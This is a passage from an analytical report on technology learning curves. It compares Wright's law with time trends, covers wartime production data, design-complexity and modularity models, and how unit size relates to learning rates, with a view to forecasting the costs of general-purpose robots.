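The laws can still be compared by their forecasts. In a hindcast, a researcher fits a law to the data up to some past date and compares its forecasts with what happened later. Nagy and colleagues tested six laws this way. Wright's law did best, with the generalised Moore's law slightly behind. A law that uses only annual output, and so attributes falling costs to economies of scale instead of experience, did worse over short periods. That suggests past production contains some information that current output does not.

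The sixth law, which combines Wright's and Moore's, fitted past data well but was dropped because its forecast errors were large and erratic, a sign that it was fitting noise. The records evidently held too little information to separate the effect of time from that of production.

Lafond and colleagues fitted six years of data at a time and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. Wright's law was again only slightly better than a time trend, even though they gave it the actual later production figures, which a real forecaster would not have. They describe the published version of Alberth's earlier study, *Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve*, as finding Wright's law vastly superior. Their own larger test agrees with Nagy's, and two similar results from overlapping data make it reasonable to expect only a small difference while production grows steadily.

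Forecasts from either law become uncertain quickly. Nagy and colleagues used the generalised Moore's law and data up to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from home solar systems. They predicted 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11.

*Will national renewable costs continue declining?* illustrates how far the two laws diverge once growth slows. It forecasts solar electricity at about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if costs keep falling at their historical yearly rate. Solar and wind deployment cannot keep growing as fast as it has recently, because at that pace the two would supply all useful energy by around 2036. With slower deployment, the forecast under Wright's law is $12 to $15. The paper considers that difference small compared with the uncertainty in the forecasts and treats the choice between the laws as an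 open question.

The difference could be much larger for general-purpose robots, since their production might double every year for a decade or stall after a few disappointing models.

### Cheaper goods sell more

Wright's law describes a correlation between production and cost. Some of that correlation exists because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper, which raises production. Research, better materials and advances in other industries can also lower a product's cost, regardless of how much of it has been made.

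The economist Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, argued that ignoring these effects creates serious problems for models that rely on learning rates. His model, as Lafond and colleagues set it out, needs four quantities:

- b, the true experience exponent
- a, the yearly fall in cost that would happen without any production
- d, the yearly growth in sales that would happen at a constant price
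- ε, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent

If price equals cost, cost falls each year by a + b × r, where r is the growth of cumulative production. Sales grow by d plus ε times that fall in cost. When growth is steady, cumulative production grows as fast as sales, so r = d + ε × (a + b × r). Solving for r and dividing the yearly fall in cost by it gives

measured exponent = (a + b × d) / (a × ε + d)

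Suppose production has no effect on cost, so b is zero. Suppose also that cost falls by 5 percent a year because of outside progress, that sales would grow by 5 percent a year at a constant price, and that each 1 percent price cut adds 1 percent to sales. Sales then grow by 10 percent a year. The measured exponent is 0.5, which looks like a learning rate of 29 percent when the true rate is zero.

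If sales grow only because the price falls, d is zero and the formula reduces to 1/ε. The measured rate then depends entirely on how buyers respond to prices and gives no information about b. With an ε of 3, the measured rate would be 21 percent, close to the figure many researchers regard as typical.

The measured exponent equals b when a is zero, meaning that all progress comes from experience. Lafond and colleagues cite evidence against this for some products. Other researchers have found substantial improvement before products reached the market, and costs that kept falling steadily when production was not growing exponentially. At one chemical company, costs followed production most closely for products on which the firm had run specific research projects. Production may have encouraged that research by making savings on each unit more valuable, in which case experience would have lowered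 costs indirectly.

Adding a time trend to the calculation rarely separates the effect of experience from that of time, because cumulative production and time rise together in ordinary data. When Nordhaus added one, some experience exponents changed by more than a factor of ten.

### The Second World War as a test

During the Second World War, unlike in ordinary markets, the needs of the battlefield largely determined how many tanks, ships and aircraft the American government ordered, so low prices were not the main reason for high output. Price was one of 12 criteria for awarding contracts in 1940, but by March 1942 officials used only three, led by speed of delivery, and price was not among them. Output also rose steeply, levelled off and then fell, which made it easier to separate the effect of experience from the effect of time.

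Lafond and colleagues give the example of an armoured car that Ford began making in May 1943. Monthly output peaked at 400 in September and had fallen sharply by the following spring, but labour hours per car kept falling more or less continuously. Mishina had found that productivity at Boeing's B-17 plant stopped rising when production slowed, but Lafond and colleagues report that this result does not hold across their data.

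The learning rates in the table are based on exponents calculated from three datasets. The calculations covered how much cost changed with cumulative production and how much with time alone.

| Data | Average monthly fall | Learning rate, ignoring time | Learning rate, allowing for time | Share of the fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours, 152 records for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 6.6% | 16% | 14% | 33% |
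| Unit costs, 523 military products | 0.8% | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract price indices, War Department branches | 0.8% | 12% | 7% | 54% |

Experience therefore accounts for roughly two-thirds of the fall in labour hours and 40 to 46 percent of the fall in costs and prices. In the 2022 published version, Lafond and colleagues describe the two influences as having "roughly similar proportions".

The evidence is strongest for labour hours. The contract-price estimate comes from only seven usable series, and its experience effect disappears when each series has its own time trend. For unit costs, the dataset contains just two dates per product. The results also depend on assumptions about pre-war production, and alternative assumptions often attribute a larger share to time. Lafond and colleagues could raise that share above about 70 percent only by assuming something implausible.

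Wartime conditions limit how far the results apply elsewhere. Factories mostly made fixed designs in large numbers, whereas modern manufacturers bring out one design after another. Contractors also had little reason to cut costs when the government would renegotiate the price afterwards, which may have slowed learning. Lafond and colleagues had no monthly data on research spending for each product, so the estimated effect of either experience or time may include some effect of research. The time trend in labour hours amounts to an improvement of about 29 percent a year, which is far too fast for ordinary background progress and presumably includes the effect of new factories and machinery.

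The study gives equally good reason to believe that production lowers cost and to doubt that it explains all of a published learning rate. That doubt has large consequences when a forecast covers a product whose production grows much faster than that of past products. Suppose a past product's cumulative production grew by 25 percent a year, its measured learning rate was 20 percent, and half of its yearly fall in cost came from time. A forecaster applies its record to the $50,000 product from the earlier example, whose makers double cumulative production every year for ten years. If experience had caused the whole fall, the cost would drop to about $5,400. With half of it due to time, the cost drops only to about $11,000, because outside progress does not speed up when factories expand faster.

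### Real differences and noise

Estimated learning rates would vary somewhat even if every technology had the same true rate. A record of 12 years gives only 11 yearly changes, and a jump in the price of oil or copper can distort several of them. Lafond and colleagues calculated separate exponents for the 118 wartime labour records with at least ten observations. They attribute the wide variation to both real differences and chance.

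A researcher can estimate the share due to chance from the standard error of each exponent, which measures how far the estimate typically falls from the true value. The error is larger when yearly costs are noisy and smaller when the record is long or production grows quickly. The figures that Lafond and colleagues published for 51 products imply a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points for the learning rate of solar modules and about 11 for urea, which has a 12-year record and much slower production growth.

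Lafond and colleagues do not report how much of the spread is noise, but their figures allow a rough calculation. Excluding the seven products with learning rates above 50 percent, the rates for the other 44 have a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the typical standard error is about 7.5 points. Because variances add, subtracting the square of the standard error from the square of the standard deviation gives the variance of the true rates, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 9 points. Allowing for the tendency of one year's cost shock to carry over into the next reduces this estimate to about 7 points.

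Noise therefore accounts for roughly half of the variance in this dataset, but real differences of 7 to 9 points remain. Weiss and colleagues found a similar 9-point spread among energy-using products, though they did not remove noise from their figure. *Wright meets Markowitz* gives a range of 5 to 40 percent for most factory studies, which is probably also wider than the range of true rates.

The remaining 7 to 9 points still include differences in method, because subtracting random noise does not correct an unsuitable count of earlier production. They also include differences between producers. In wartime shipbuilding, learning rates varied more between shipyards than between types of vessel in the same yard, which suggests that management mattered as much as the product.

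## Design complexity and modularity

Some of the remaining differences between products' learning rates may come from design complexity, a measure of how many other parts must change when one part changes. In Roberts's interview *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, Abhishek Malhotra and Tobias Schmidt say that design complexity and the need for customisation help explain why some clean energy technologies get cheaper much faster than others. In a mathematical model by McNerney and colleagues, trial and error alone produces Wright's law, and the learning rate depends on how tightly a product's parts are linked.

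### Parts, links and trials

The model represents a product as a list of n parts whose costs add up to the product's cost. A "part" can also be a step in a manufacturing process, such as moving a box across a room, which a factory might do with a forklift and later with a conveyor belt.

Changing one part often forces changes in others. A heavier motor may need a stronger bracket and thicker wiring. Engineers record these links in a design structure matrix, a square grid with one row and one column for every part. A mark in a column means that changing the column's part affects the row's part. Every part affects itself, so the diagonal is always full. The number of marks in a column, d, is the number of parts that change when engineers change that column's part, including the part itself.

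Each attempt to improve the product has four steps:

1. Pick a part at random.
2. Use the matrix to find every part that a change to it affects.
3. Draw a new random cost for each of those parts.
4. Add up the new costs. If the total is lower than the old total for the same parts, keep all the new costs. Otherwise, keep all the old ones.

Because of the fourth step, switching to a cheaper motor fails if the bracket and wiring it needs add more cost than the motor saves. A change can also succeed even if one part in the group becomes more expensive.

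Engineers do not pick parts at random, and McNerney and colleagues accept that a designer who understands the product should do better than random choice. They argue that the model can still describe research, investment or practice on the factory floor, as long as progress comes from trying things and keeping what works.

### From trials to Wright's law

In the simplest case, a product has a single part whose cost lies between 0 and 1, and each trial produces a new version that is equally likely to cost anything in that range. Half of all trials produce a cheaper version when the part costs 0.5, and a quarter do when it costs 0.25. A successful trial halves the cost on average, because the new cost is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and the old one. It therefore takes about two trials to go from 0.5 to 0.25, four more to reach 0.125 and another eight to reach 0.0625. Each halving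 takes twice as many trials as the one before, so cost halves each time the total number of trials doubles.

In symbols, the expected saving per trial is the chance of success, c, times the average saving, c/2:

dc/dt = −c²/2

where t is the number of trials so far. After many trials, the solution is proportional to 1/t.

Two changes make the model more general. The first allows for the possibility that cheap versions are rarer than assumed so far. McNerney and colleagues assume that, when c is small, the chance of a new version costing less than c is proportional to c^γ, where γ measures how difficult it is to improve one part. Halving c halves this chance if γ is 1, as before, and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2.

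The other change is that a trial may affect d parts at once, and their combined new cost must be below their combined old cost, C. With two parts and γ = 1, the possible pairs of new costs fill a square. The pairs that add up to less than C fill a triangle in one corner, with an area of C²/2. Halving C cuts the triangle to a quarter of its size. With three parts, the successful combinations fill a pyramid in the corner of a cube, and halving C cuts it to an eighth. In general, the chance of success is proportional to C^(γd). A successful trial still saves a fixed fraction of C on average, so the expected saving per trial is proportional to C^(γd) × C. If every part affects the same number of parts, the product's total cost c follows

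dc/dt = −K × c^(γd + 1)

where K is a constant. Integrating gives

c^(−γd) = c(0)^(−γd) + γd × K × t

After many trials, the starting cost c(0) no longer matters, and c is proportional to t^(−1/(γd)). This is Wright's law with trials in place of units, and the experience exponent is

α = 1/(γd)

The learning rate is therefore 1 − 2^(−1/(γd)), and the cost halves after γd doublings. The table applies this formula to the $50,000 product from the earlier example, assuming that trials are proportional to cumulative production.

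| γd | Exponent α | Learning rate | Growth in cumulative production needed to halve the cost | Cost after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 2 times | $50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 29% | 4 times | $1,600 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 21% | 8 times | $5,000 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 13% | 32 times | $12,500 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 7% | 1,024 times | $25,000 |

Recorded learning rates can be converted into γd in the same way. The energy reviews' median of about 17 percent corresponds to a γd of 3.7, the Model T's 14 percent to 4.6, and the transistor's 44 percent to 1.2. These values only restate the learning rates, since nobody measured the complexity of these products to get them.

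The model's result depends on the assumption that trials are proportional to production. McNerney and colleagues list investment, installed capacity, research spending and time as other possible stand-ins for the number of trials, and note that researchers disagree about which is best. If trials grow by a constant percentage each year regardless of production, the model gives the generalised Moore's law instead. It therefore cannot show whether experience or time causes costs to fall.

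The model keeps only changes that reduce cost, so it can never produce a negative learning rate like those of the TriStar or American reactors. It also allows the cost of every part to fall towards zero, although a real part always needs some material.

### The number of parts

The number of parts, n, affects only the constant K, which is proportional to 1/n. With more parts, each trial affects a smaller share of the product. If d is the same, a product with 30 parts needs three times as many trials as one with 10 parts to achieve the same percentage fall in cost. Adding parts therefore moves the curve to the right on a logarithmic chart without changing its long-run slope. In simulations by McNerney and colleagues, the cost curves for products with 10 and 30 parts both approached the slope that the formula predicts.

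More parts lengthen the early phase, when cost falls more slowly than it does in the long run. This phase starts to end after t₀ trials. For a product with a γd of 3, doubling the number of trials from 0.1t₀ to 0.2t₀ cuts the cost by only 3 percent. Doubling it from t₀ to 2t₀ cuts the cost by 13 percent, and the reduction from later doublings approaches 21 percent. If the model is right, a learning rate estimated from the first few doublings of a product with many parts could be much lower than its long-run rate.

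### How one part can slow down the rest

In most real products, some parts affect many others and some affect only themselves. The table is an invented matrix for a cordless vacuum cleaner with four parts. Changing the housing affects the other three parts because they are all mounted in it.

| Part affected | Housing changes | Motor changes | Battery changes | Brush changes | Smallest d in the row |
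|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | × | | | | 4 |
| Motor | × | × | × | | 2 |
| Battery | × | | × | | 2 |
| Brush | × | × | | × | 1 |
| **d (marks in the column)** | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | |

A part can get cheaper in any trial that affects it, and trials that affect fewer parts succeed more often. The motor, for example, can improve through changes to the housing, which affect all four parts (d = 4), or through changes to the motor itself or the battery, which each affect two (d = 2). Its long-run pace of improvement depends on the smallest d, which is 2. The housing can improve only through changes to itself, so its smallest d is 4.

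The part that improves most slowly eventually determines how fast the whole product improves. McNerney and colleagues therefore define design complexity, d*, as the largest of the row values, which here is 4. With γ = 1, the long-run learning rate is 16 percent. Using the average of the four columns, 2.25, would have given 27 percent.

The housing matters so much because it gradually becomes most of the cost. Suppose each part starts at a quarter of the total and follows its own long-run rate from the beginning. The vacuum cleaner's cost then falls by 31 percent in the first doubling but only 20 percent in the tenth, when the housing makes up 74 percent of the remaining cost.

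Engineers can speed up learning only by easing this bottleneck. If they gave the housing standard mounts, so that it could change without affecting anything else, d* would fall to 2 and the long-run learning rate would rise to 29 percent. Redesigning the motor so that it no longer affects the brush would leave d* at 4.

The rule can also give odd results. If engineers redesigned the brush so that changing it also affected the housing, the brush's d would rise from 1 to 2. They could then improve the housing by changing only two parts, so d* would fall to 2 and the model would predict faster learning even though the parts had become more interdependent. This happens because, in the model, every forced change is another chance to find a cheaper version. In practice, having to change the housing whenever the brush changes is more likely to be a hindrance.

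Bottlenecks also affect how smoothly costs fall. McNerney and colleagues simulated three products with seven parts, running each 50,000 times. In one, four parts tied as the slowest to improve, each with a value of 2, and costs fell steadily. In another, the slowest part had a value of 4 and the next slowest had 2. Trials rarely improved the slowest part, but when they did, its cost sometimes dropped sharply, so the product's total cost stayed flat for long periods and then fell suddenly. A short cost record for such a product could show almost no learning or an implausibly high rate, depending on whether it included one of the drops.

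### Modular designs

An interface is the set of rules for how two parts connect, such as the shape and voltage of a battery connector. A product is modular to the extent that designers can change one part without changing the others, as long as the changed part still follows those rules. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) uses Baldwin and Clark's (2000) definition of a module as a unit whose elements depend strongly on one another and only weakly on elements in other units.

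In a design structure matrix, the marks for a perfectly modular product form separate blocks along the diagonal. If all the parts within each block affect one another, d* is the number of parts in the largest block. A product made of ten modules with three parts each has a d* of 3 and, with γ = 1, a learning rate of 21 percent. Adding one module with 12 interdependent parts cuts the long-run rate to 6 percent. In the model, a product's cost falls quickly with production only if all its modules are simple.

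Physics limits how independent designers can make a machine's parts. *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement* (Basnet and Magee, 2017) summarises Daniel Whitney's argument that this limit is tighter for machines combining mechanical, electrical and optical parts than for computer chips. These machines handle a lot of power, and passing power efficiently between parts requires matching them, so changing one usually means changing the other. High power also causes side effects, such as waste heat, that designers must predict and control. Limits on weight and size encourage designers to give one part several jobs, which creates more links. Chips process information at very low power, so their designers can deliberately mismatch components to keep them independent. By this argument, a robot's motors and gears will be harder to make independent of each other than the circuits on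 its chips.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues provide evidence that modular products have more predictable costs. They compared the actual and estimated costs of 11,011 projects of 23 types, measured from the final decision to build. On average, solar projects cost 1 percent more than estimated and nuclear plants 120 percent more. Only 2 percent of solar projects exceeded their estimates by more than half, compared with 55 percent of nuclear plants. Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute the difference to modularity, since builders make a solar farm by repeating one basic unit, while most nuclear plants are designed for their site.

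Cost overruns are weak evidence about learning rates. An overrun measures how well planners predicted the cost of one project, which is little help in judging whether the next one will be cheaper. Fossil-fuel power plants overran by 18 percent on average, less than most project types, but published learning rates for coal plants average only about 8 percent. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also did not measure how modular each type of project was. Solar and nuclear projects differ in unit size and in other ways that could explain the gap in overruns.

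### A related model based on time

Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, use the same d to explain why some technologies improve faster each year than others. They assume that inventors in every field draw on a shared pool of technical ideas and enlarge it by combining existing ones. In their main example, each idea is paired with another once a year, and a quarter of the pairs produce a new idea. There are half as many pairs as ideas, so the pool grows by an eighth every year. This growth is exponential because more ideas allow more combinations.

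A new idea improves a product only if the product's parts can accommodate it, which is harder when they are tightly linked. The yearly rate of improvement is

A × (1/d) × K

where K is now the yearly growth rate of the pool of ideas. A measures how strongly performance responds to a change in a key dimension of the design. Shrinking the features of a chip by 10 percent increases its computing speed per unit of volume by more than a third. Making a combustion engine 10 percent larger in each dimension improves its power per unit of volume by 10 percent or less.

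In the model of McNerney and colleagues, Sahal's identity gives a yearly fall in cost of r/(γd), where r is the growth rate of experience. The two models' formulas are the same if r is the growth rate of the pool of ideas and A = 1/γ.

They differ mainly in where trials come from. In Basnet and Magee's model, every new idea is available to every field, so building more units of a product does not make it improve faster. They cite an earlier study that found no correlation between a technology's rate of improvement and its number of patents. If the model is applied to manufacturing costs, it conflicts with the wartime labour records, which showed an effect of production separate from time. The two findings may be compatible, because Basnet and Magee study how performance improves over successive designs, while many wartime factories were making fixed designs.

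They argue that their model could explain why the technologies they studied improve by 3 to 65 percent a year, a 22-fold range. They think d could reasonably vary from 1 to 6 and estimate that A is three to four times as high for chips as for combustion engines, which together would give an 18- to 24-fold range. This agreement is not strong evidence for the model, because the upper limit of 6 is a judgement and the estimate of A compares only two technologies.

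### Testing the models

A direct test would measure d* for many products and check whether the more complex ones had lower learning rates. McNerney and colleagues suggested this test but pointed out that γ is hard to measure separately, so a researcher would have to assume that γ is the same for all products or that its variations average out.

Assuming that γ is always 1 is risky because d depends on how finely the researcher lists the parts. Take a battery made of four parts that all affect one another, each with a γ of 1. If the researcher lists the four parts separately, d is 4. If the researcher lists the battery as one part, d is 1, but its γ is 4, because a cheaper version of the whole battery is as hard to find as a cheaper combination of all four parts. γd is 4 either way, so the true learning rate is 16 percent. A researcher who assumed that γ was always 1 would predict 16 percent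 from the detailed list and 50 percent from the short one.

There are also few matrices to use. Building one for a complex product such as a jet engine means interviewing many of the engineers who worked on it. In 2017, Basnet and Magee knew of only one published matrix for a technology whose rate of improvement was also known.

*Quantifying the impact of product changes on manufacturing performance* (Dooper, Etman and Alblas, 2022) reports a small experiment in which people assembled two Lego machines five times each. The complexity scores calculated from the machines' matrices were 166 for the simple one and 244 for the complex one. Only eight people built both. Average assembly time did not differ significantly between the machines, though the complex one took longer on the fifth attempt. Dooper and colleagues suggest that complexity increases the assembly time people eventually settle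 at, whereas McNerney and colleagues predict that it slows learning. Five attempts are too few to test either idea.

In the experiment, people slowed down significantly more when they switched from the simple machine to the complex one than when they switched the other way. The complex machine was mostly the simple one with parts added, so switching to it meant learning new assembly steps, while switching to the simple one mostly meant leaving steps out. If factories behave similarly, the setback Hirschmann saw when aircraft makers introduced a new model should depend mainly on how much of the design is new.

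Other factory research supports a link between complexity and cost but doesn't measure how complexity affects the learning rate. According to Verna, Genta and Galetto, studies of manual assembly show that assembly time and defects rise more than proportionally with complexity. A complex product could therefore be expensive at every stage, yet its cost could still fall by the same percentage each time cumulative output doubles. *Experience-based learning in innovation and production*, a study of 294 product platforms, found that how and where a company learns depends partly on the complexity of its components and subsystems.

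The closest thing to a direct test is a 2017 study by Basnet and Magee. They estimated how strongly parts interact in 27 technologies, from batteries to aircraft, by searching for six words in the 100 most-cited patents for each. The words included "prevent", "undesirable" and "overcome", which inventors often use when one part of a design causes trouble for another. They chose the words by reading 60 patents closely, and dropped "problem" because almost half of its uses were unrelated to interactions.

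Technologies whose patents used these words less often improved faster. The correlation between the yearly rate of improvement and the inverse of the word count was 0.56 (p = 0.002). Basnet and Magee also took 20 random groups of 14 technologies and found correlations from 0.41 to 0.81. These results show that no single technology drives the correlation, but they do not independently confirm it because the groups overlap heavily.

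The word count may partly reflect a technology's age. Aircraft, power transmission and milling machines had some of the highest counts, while CT scanners, MRI machines and 3D printing had some of the lowest. Most of the technologies with high counts are much older, and inventors in a mature field may write more about the faults of existing designs. The study also measured improvement per year, so a technology could rank highly because its production was growing quickly, even if its learning rate was ordinary.

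A correlation of 0.56 means the word count accounts for about 31 percent of the variation in improvement rates. If complexity explained the same share of the variation in learning rates, knowing a product's complexity would reduce the standard deviation of its predicted learning rate from 9 percentage points to about 7.5.

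## Unit size, standardisation and customisation

Design complexity is hard to measure, but a product's size and price are usually easy to find. Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020), in *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, used size and price to test whether small energy technologies have higher learning rates than large ones. They call a technology granular if each unit is small and cheap and people get more capacity by adding units, as they do with solar panels. Lumpy technologies have large, expensive, indivisible units, and engineers tend to get more capacity by making the next unit bigger, as they did with power stations.

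### Do small products learn faster?

Wilson and colleagues measured unit size in megawatts and unit cost in dollars per unit. Because the two rise together so closely, the researchers treated either one as a measure of how granular a technology is. They found that technologies with smaller units tended to have higher learning rates. A line fitted to learning rates against unit size accounted for 33% of the variance in those rates (R² = 0.33).

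An R² of 0.33 leaves two-thirds of the variance in learning rates unexplained. Weiss and colleagues found a standard deviation of 9 percentage points among energy-using products. If unit size explained a third of that variance, the standard deviation would fall only to about 7.4 points, because it is the square root of the variance. If the regression line predicted a learning rate of 18 percent for a small product, about a third of such products would still have rates below 11 or above 25 percent.

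The figure of 0.33 is uncertain. The p-value of 0.0007 implies a sample of about 31 technologies, and a sample that size is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 8 to 60 percent. Wilson and colleagues also name nuclear power and flue gas desulphurisation (equipment that removes sulphur dioxide from a power station's exhaust) as outliers with very low, negative learning rates. Both come in large units, so they pull down one end of the line and probably make the relationship look stronger than it would without them.

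*Evaluating the Role of Unit Size in Learning-by-Doing of Energy Technologies* (Sweerts, Detz and van der Zwaan, 2020) made a similar comparison using published rates for 41 technologies and found a weaker relationship, with an R² of 0.22. On the fitted line, the learning rate rises by 1.5 points each time unit size falls tenfold. The fitted rate is above 17 percent for units smaller than 10 kilowatts and below 11 percent for units larger than 100 megawatts. If two technologies started at the same cost, one with an 11 percent learning rate would be about four times as expensive as one with a 17 percent rate after 20 doublings of cumulative production.

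Extending the line to a machine rated at 1 kilowatt gives a learning rate of 18 to 19 percent. A tenfold error in the robot's power rating would change this by only 1.5 percentage points, and the scatter around the line is a much larger source of uncertainty.

The relationship between unit size and learning rate may also reflect other ways in which household goods differ from power stations, such as stronger competition or longer production runs. The 18 technologies in the sample that use energy, such as appliances and vehicles, had an average learning rate of 20 percent. The 11 that store energy averaged 14 percent and the 12 that supply it averaged 10 percent. A rough calculation from these averages and their confidence intervals suggests that the three categories account for about a fifth of the variance in learning rates, about as much as unit size does.

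Sweerts and colleagues raise this objection themselves, saying that separate lines for the three categories cast doubt on a comparison across all of them. They add that the published rates come from different methods and from technologies at different stages of maturity. However, they found little or no relationship between a technology's learning rate and how much of it had been installed worldwide, so the technologies with high learning rates were not simply those installed least.

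*Demand technologies show high learning rates*, a chart from the United Nations climate panel (IPCC), presents the same 41 rates as evidence that small technologies have higher learning rates. It does not independently confirm the result because it adds no new data.

### Learning rates without the effect of larger units

A conventional learning rate for power plants includes the saving from building larger plants. *Separating Economies of Scale and Learning Effects in Technology Cost Improvements* (Healey, 2015) describes a way to remove this saving, called de-scaling. Healey later co-wrote the study by Wilson and colleagues, which uses the same idea.

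Suppose builders have completed 10 power plants of 100 megawatts each. By the time they have completed 40, their newest plants have a capacity of 400 megawatts, and total capacity has grown from 1,000 to 8,000 megawatts. The cost has fallen from $2,000 to $1,500 per kilowatt. De-scaling then has four steps:

1. Calculate the conventional learning rate. Cost fell by 25 percent over three doublings of capacity, which gives 9.1 percent.
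2. Find out how much cost depends on plant size alone. Healey's midpoint estimate for coal plants implies that doubling the size cuts the cost per kilowatt by about 10 percent. Quadrupling it would cut $2,000 to about $1,620.
3. Take the fall that size does not explain, from $1,620 to $1,500, which is 7.7 percent.
4. Spread this over the two doublings in the number of plants. The de-scaled learning rate is 3.9 percent.

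Healey applied the method to 16 cost records. It lowered the median learning rate per doubling of capacity from 6.5 to 2.4 percent, but raised the rate for heat pumps from 14 to 25 percent. The average heat pump had halved in size, and smaller pumps cost more per kilowatt, which had hidden some of the learning.

These results depend heavily on the assumed effect of size. For Danish wind turbines, the de-scaled rate ranges from 3 to 18 percent, depending on which published estimate of the size effect is used. A statistical model cannot reliably separate the effects of size and experience in many of Healey's records, because unit size and cumulative capacity rose almost in step, with correlations above 0.9.

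Wilson and colleagues repeated their test using de-scaled learning rates per doubling of the number of units, and the R² was again 0.33. Savings from building bigger units therefore probably did not create the original relationship. But the p-value of 0.025 implies a sample of only about 15 technologies, so the true share of variation explained could be anywhere from about 1 to 70 percent.

A later paper, *Learning, economies of scale, and knowledge gap effects* (Pratama, Gidden and colleagues, 2025), covers only power plants but measures more of the effects separately. It estimates how cost changes with the number of units built, the size of each unit and the number of units in each project. It also allows for extra cost when builders increase unit size faster than their experience supports. The table gives some of its results.

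| Technology | Conventional learning rate | Learning rate per doubling of units, without size effects | Saving from doubling unit size | Saving from doubling units per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large solar farms | 27% | 22% | Panel size assumed constant | 22% |
| Solar thermal plants (mirrors that concentrate heat) | 15% | 19% | 3% | 20% |
| Coal plants | 8% | 14% | 14% | 0% |
| Onshore wind | 9% | 5% | 14% | 0% |
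| Combined-cycle gas plants | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Nuclear plants after 1967 | −15% | −17% | 0% | 0% |
| Offshore wind | −7% | −28% | 48% | 0% |

Solar farms, which have by far the smallest units, had the highest learning rate. Unit size is a poor guide to the learning rates of the other technologies, since the rate for coal plants was about three times that for onshore wind turbines, which are much smaller. Pratama and colleagues also found that their learning rates varied more between periods than their estimates of the savings from size did.

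De-scaled rates are the better comparison for general-purpose robots. A robot has to fit through doorways and work in spaces built for people, so its maker cannot keep cutting costs by making it bigger, as the makers of boilers and wind turbines did.

### How small units could speed up learning

Small units let a producer try more things for the same money. Healey's record ends in 1996, when new American reactors had an average capacity of 1,210 megawatts and cost about $3,240 per kilowatt in 2004 dollars, or $3.9 billion each. In 2001, a 127-watt solar module cost about $490 in the same dollars, so the money for one reactor would have bought about 8 million modules.

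A factory makes many identical modules in a row, so not every module is a trial. But a factory that changed its process once every 10,000 modules would still get 800 trials from 8 million modules, while the reactor builder would get one. Going from the first unit to the 1,024th takes ten doublings of cumulative production, which at these prices would cost about $500,000 for modules and $4 trillion for reactors.

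Having more trials does not explain why small products would have a higher learning rate, because a learning rate measures the fall in cost per doubling. In the model of McNerney and colleagues, a product that gets ten times as many trials from each unit costs less but has the same learning rate. More trials make each doubling cheaper and quicker, but small products have a higher learning rate only if each doubling also cuts their cost by a larger percentage.

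Costs might fall faster for smaller units partly because producers can apply lessons from one unit to the next sooner. Climateer's *Which Technologies Have Learning Curves?* estimates that a nuclear plant can take ten years from feasibility study to start-up, so testing a new idea can take ten years as well. A country that launches three such projects a year will have launched 30, or almost five doublings, before the first plant starts up and provides any operating experience. In the interview with Roberts, Schmidt adds that engineers who think of an improvement to a large plant have to wait for the next one to try it, and it may not work as they hoped.

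Sweerts and colleagues argue that makers of small, mass-produced products can introduce new designs more often and scrap bad ones sooner. Small products also wear out sooner. Wilson and colleagues found that unit cost accounts for 80 percent of the variance in how long energy technologies last, and that cheaper ones have shorter lives. Customers who replace a product every few years give its maker regular chances to sell them a better version.

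Factory production is another possible reason, because workers on a production line repeat the same steps under the same conditions, which makes it easier to see whether a change has helped. The University of Amsterdam's *Think small learn fast might be the way to go* (2020) gives the example of electrolysers, machines that use electricity to make hydrogen. A company could build a gigawatt-scale plant from many small electrolysers made on an automated line, or from fewer units of several megawatts each. Remko Detz, a researcher on the Sweerts study, thinks the small units could get cheaper faster because the factory can adopt small improvements quickly.

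The cost of making each unit also falls as factories grow. Wilson and colleagues cite an estimate that larger factories explain more than a third of the fall in solar module costs between 2001 and 2012. This is a problem for their second test, because de-scaling removes the savings from building bigger units, which mostly benefit large technologies, but not the savings from bigger factories, which mostly benefit small ones. Factory scale therefore probably explains some of the apparent advantage of small products. A forecaster can still include that effect in a learning rate for robots, provided that robot factories grow as those earlier factories did.

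Making units larger can cut costs as much as making more of them, or more. Sweerts and colleagues cite Dahlgren and others, who concluded that mass-producing small units generally saves as much as building large ones. For onshore wind, doubling the size of the turbines cut costs about three times as much as doubling their number. Larger plants explain almost three-quarters of the fall in the cost of American coal power between 1908 and 1970, according to a study that Wilson and colleagues cite.

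### The grid of design complexity and customisation

In *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (2020), Malhotra and Schmidt reviewed published learning rates for low-carbon technologies. They sorted the technologies by design complexity and by customisation (how far each unit must be adapted to its site, user or task), and used these features to explain why the rates differ.

Design complexity and customisation each have three levels, which gives a grid of nine squares. The levels of design complexity are simple, design-intensive and complex. In Schmidt's examples, a phone with a bigger battery at the same voltage works as before, but a wind turbine with longer blades may fall apart. The levels of customisation are standardised, mass-customised and customised. A mass-customised product has a standard core with some adaptation, such as a rooftop solar system whose mounts suit the roof.

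Malhotra and Schmidt group the nine squares into three types. The last column of the table adds learning rates from the collections described earlier and from Healey.

| Type | Place on the grid | Examples | Recorded learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple and standardised | Solar modules, LED lamps | Solar modules: 18 to 23% |
| 2 | Design-intensive, mass-customised or both | Cars, wind turbines, rooftop solar systems | Model T Ford: 14%; wind turbines: 5%; American solar systems for homes and businesses: 18% |
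| 3 | Complex, customised or both | Nuclear plants, combined-cycle gas plants, insulating existing buildings, biomass power with carbon capture | Nuclear plants: below zero to 6%; combined-cycle gas plants: −11 to 34% |

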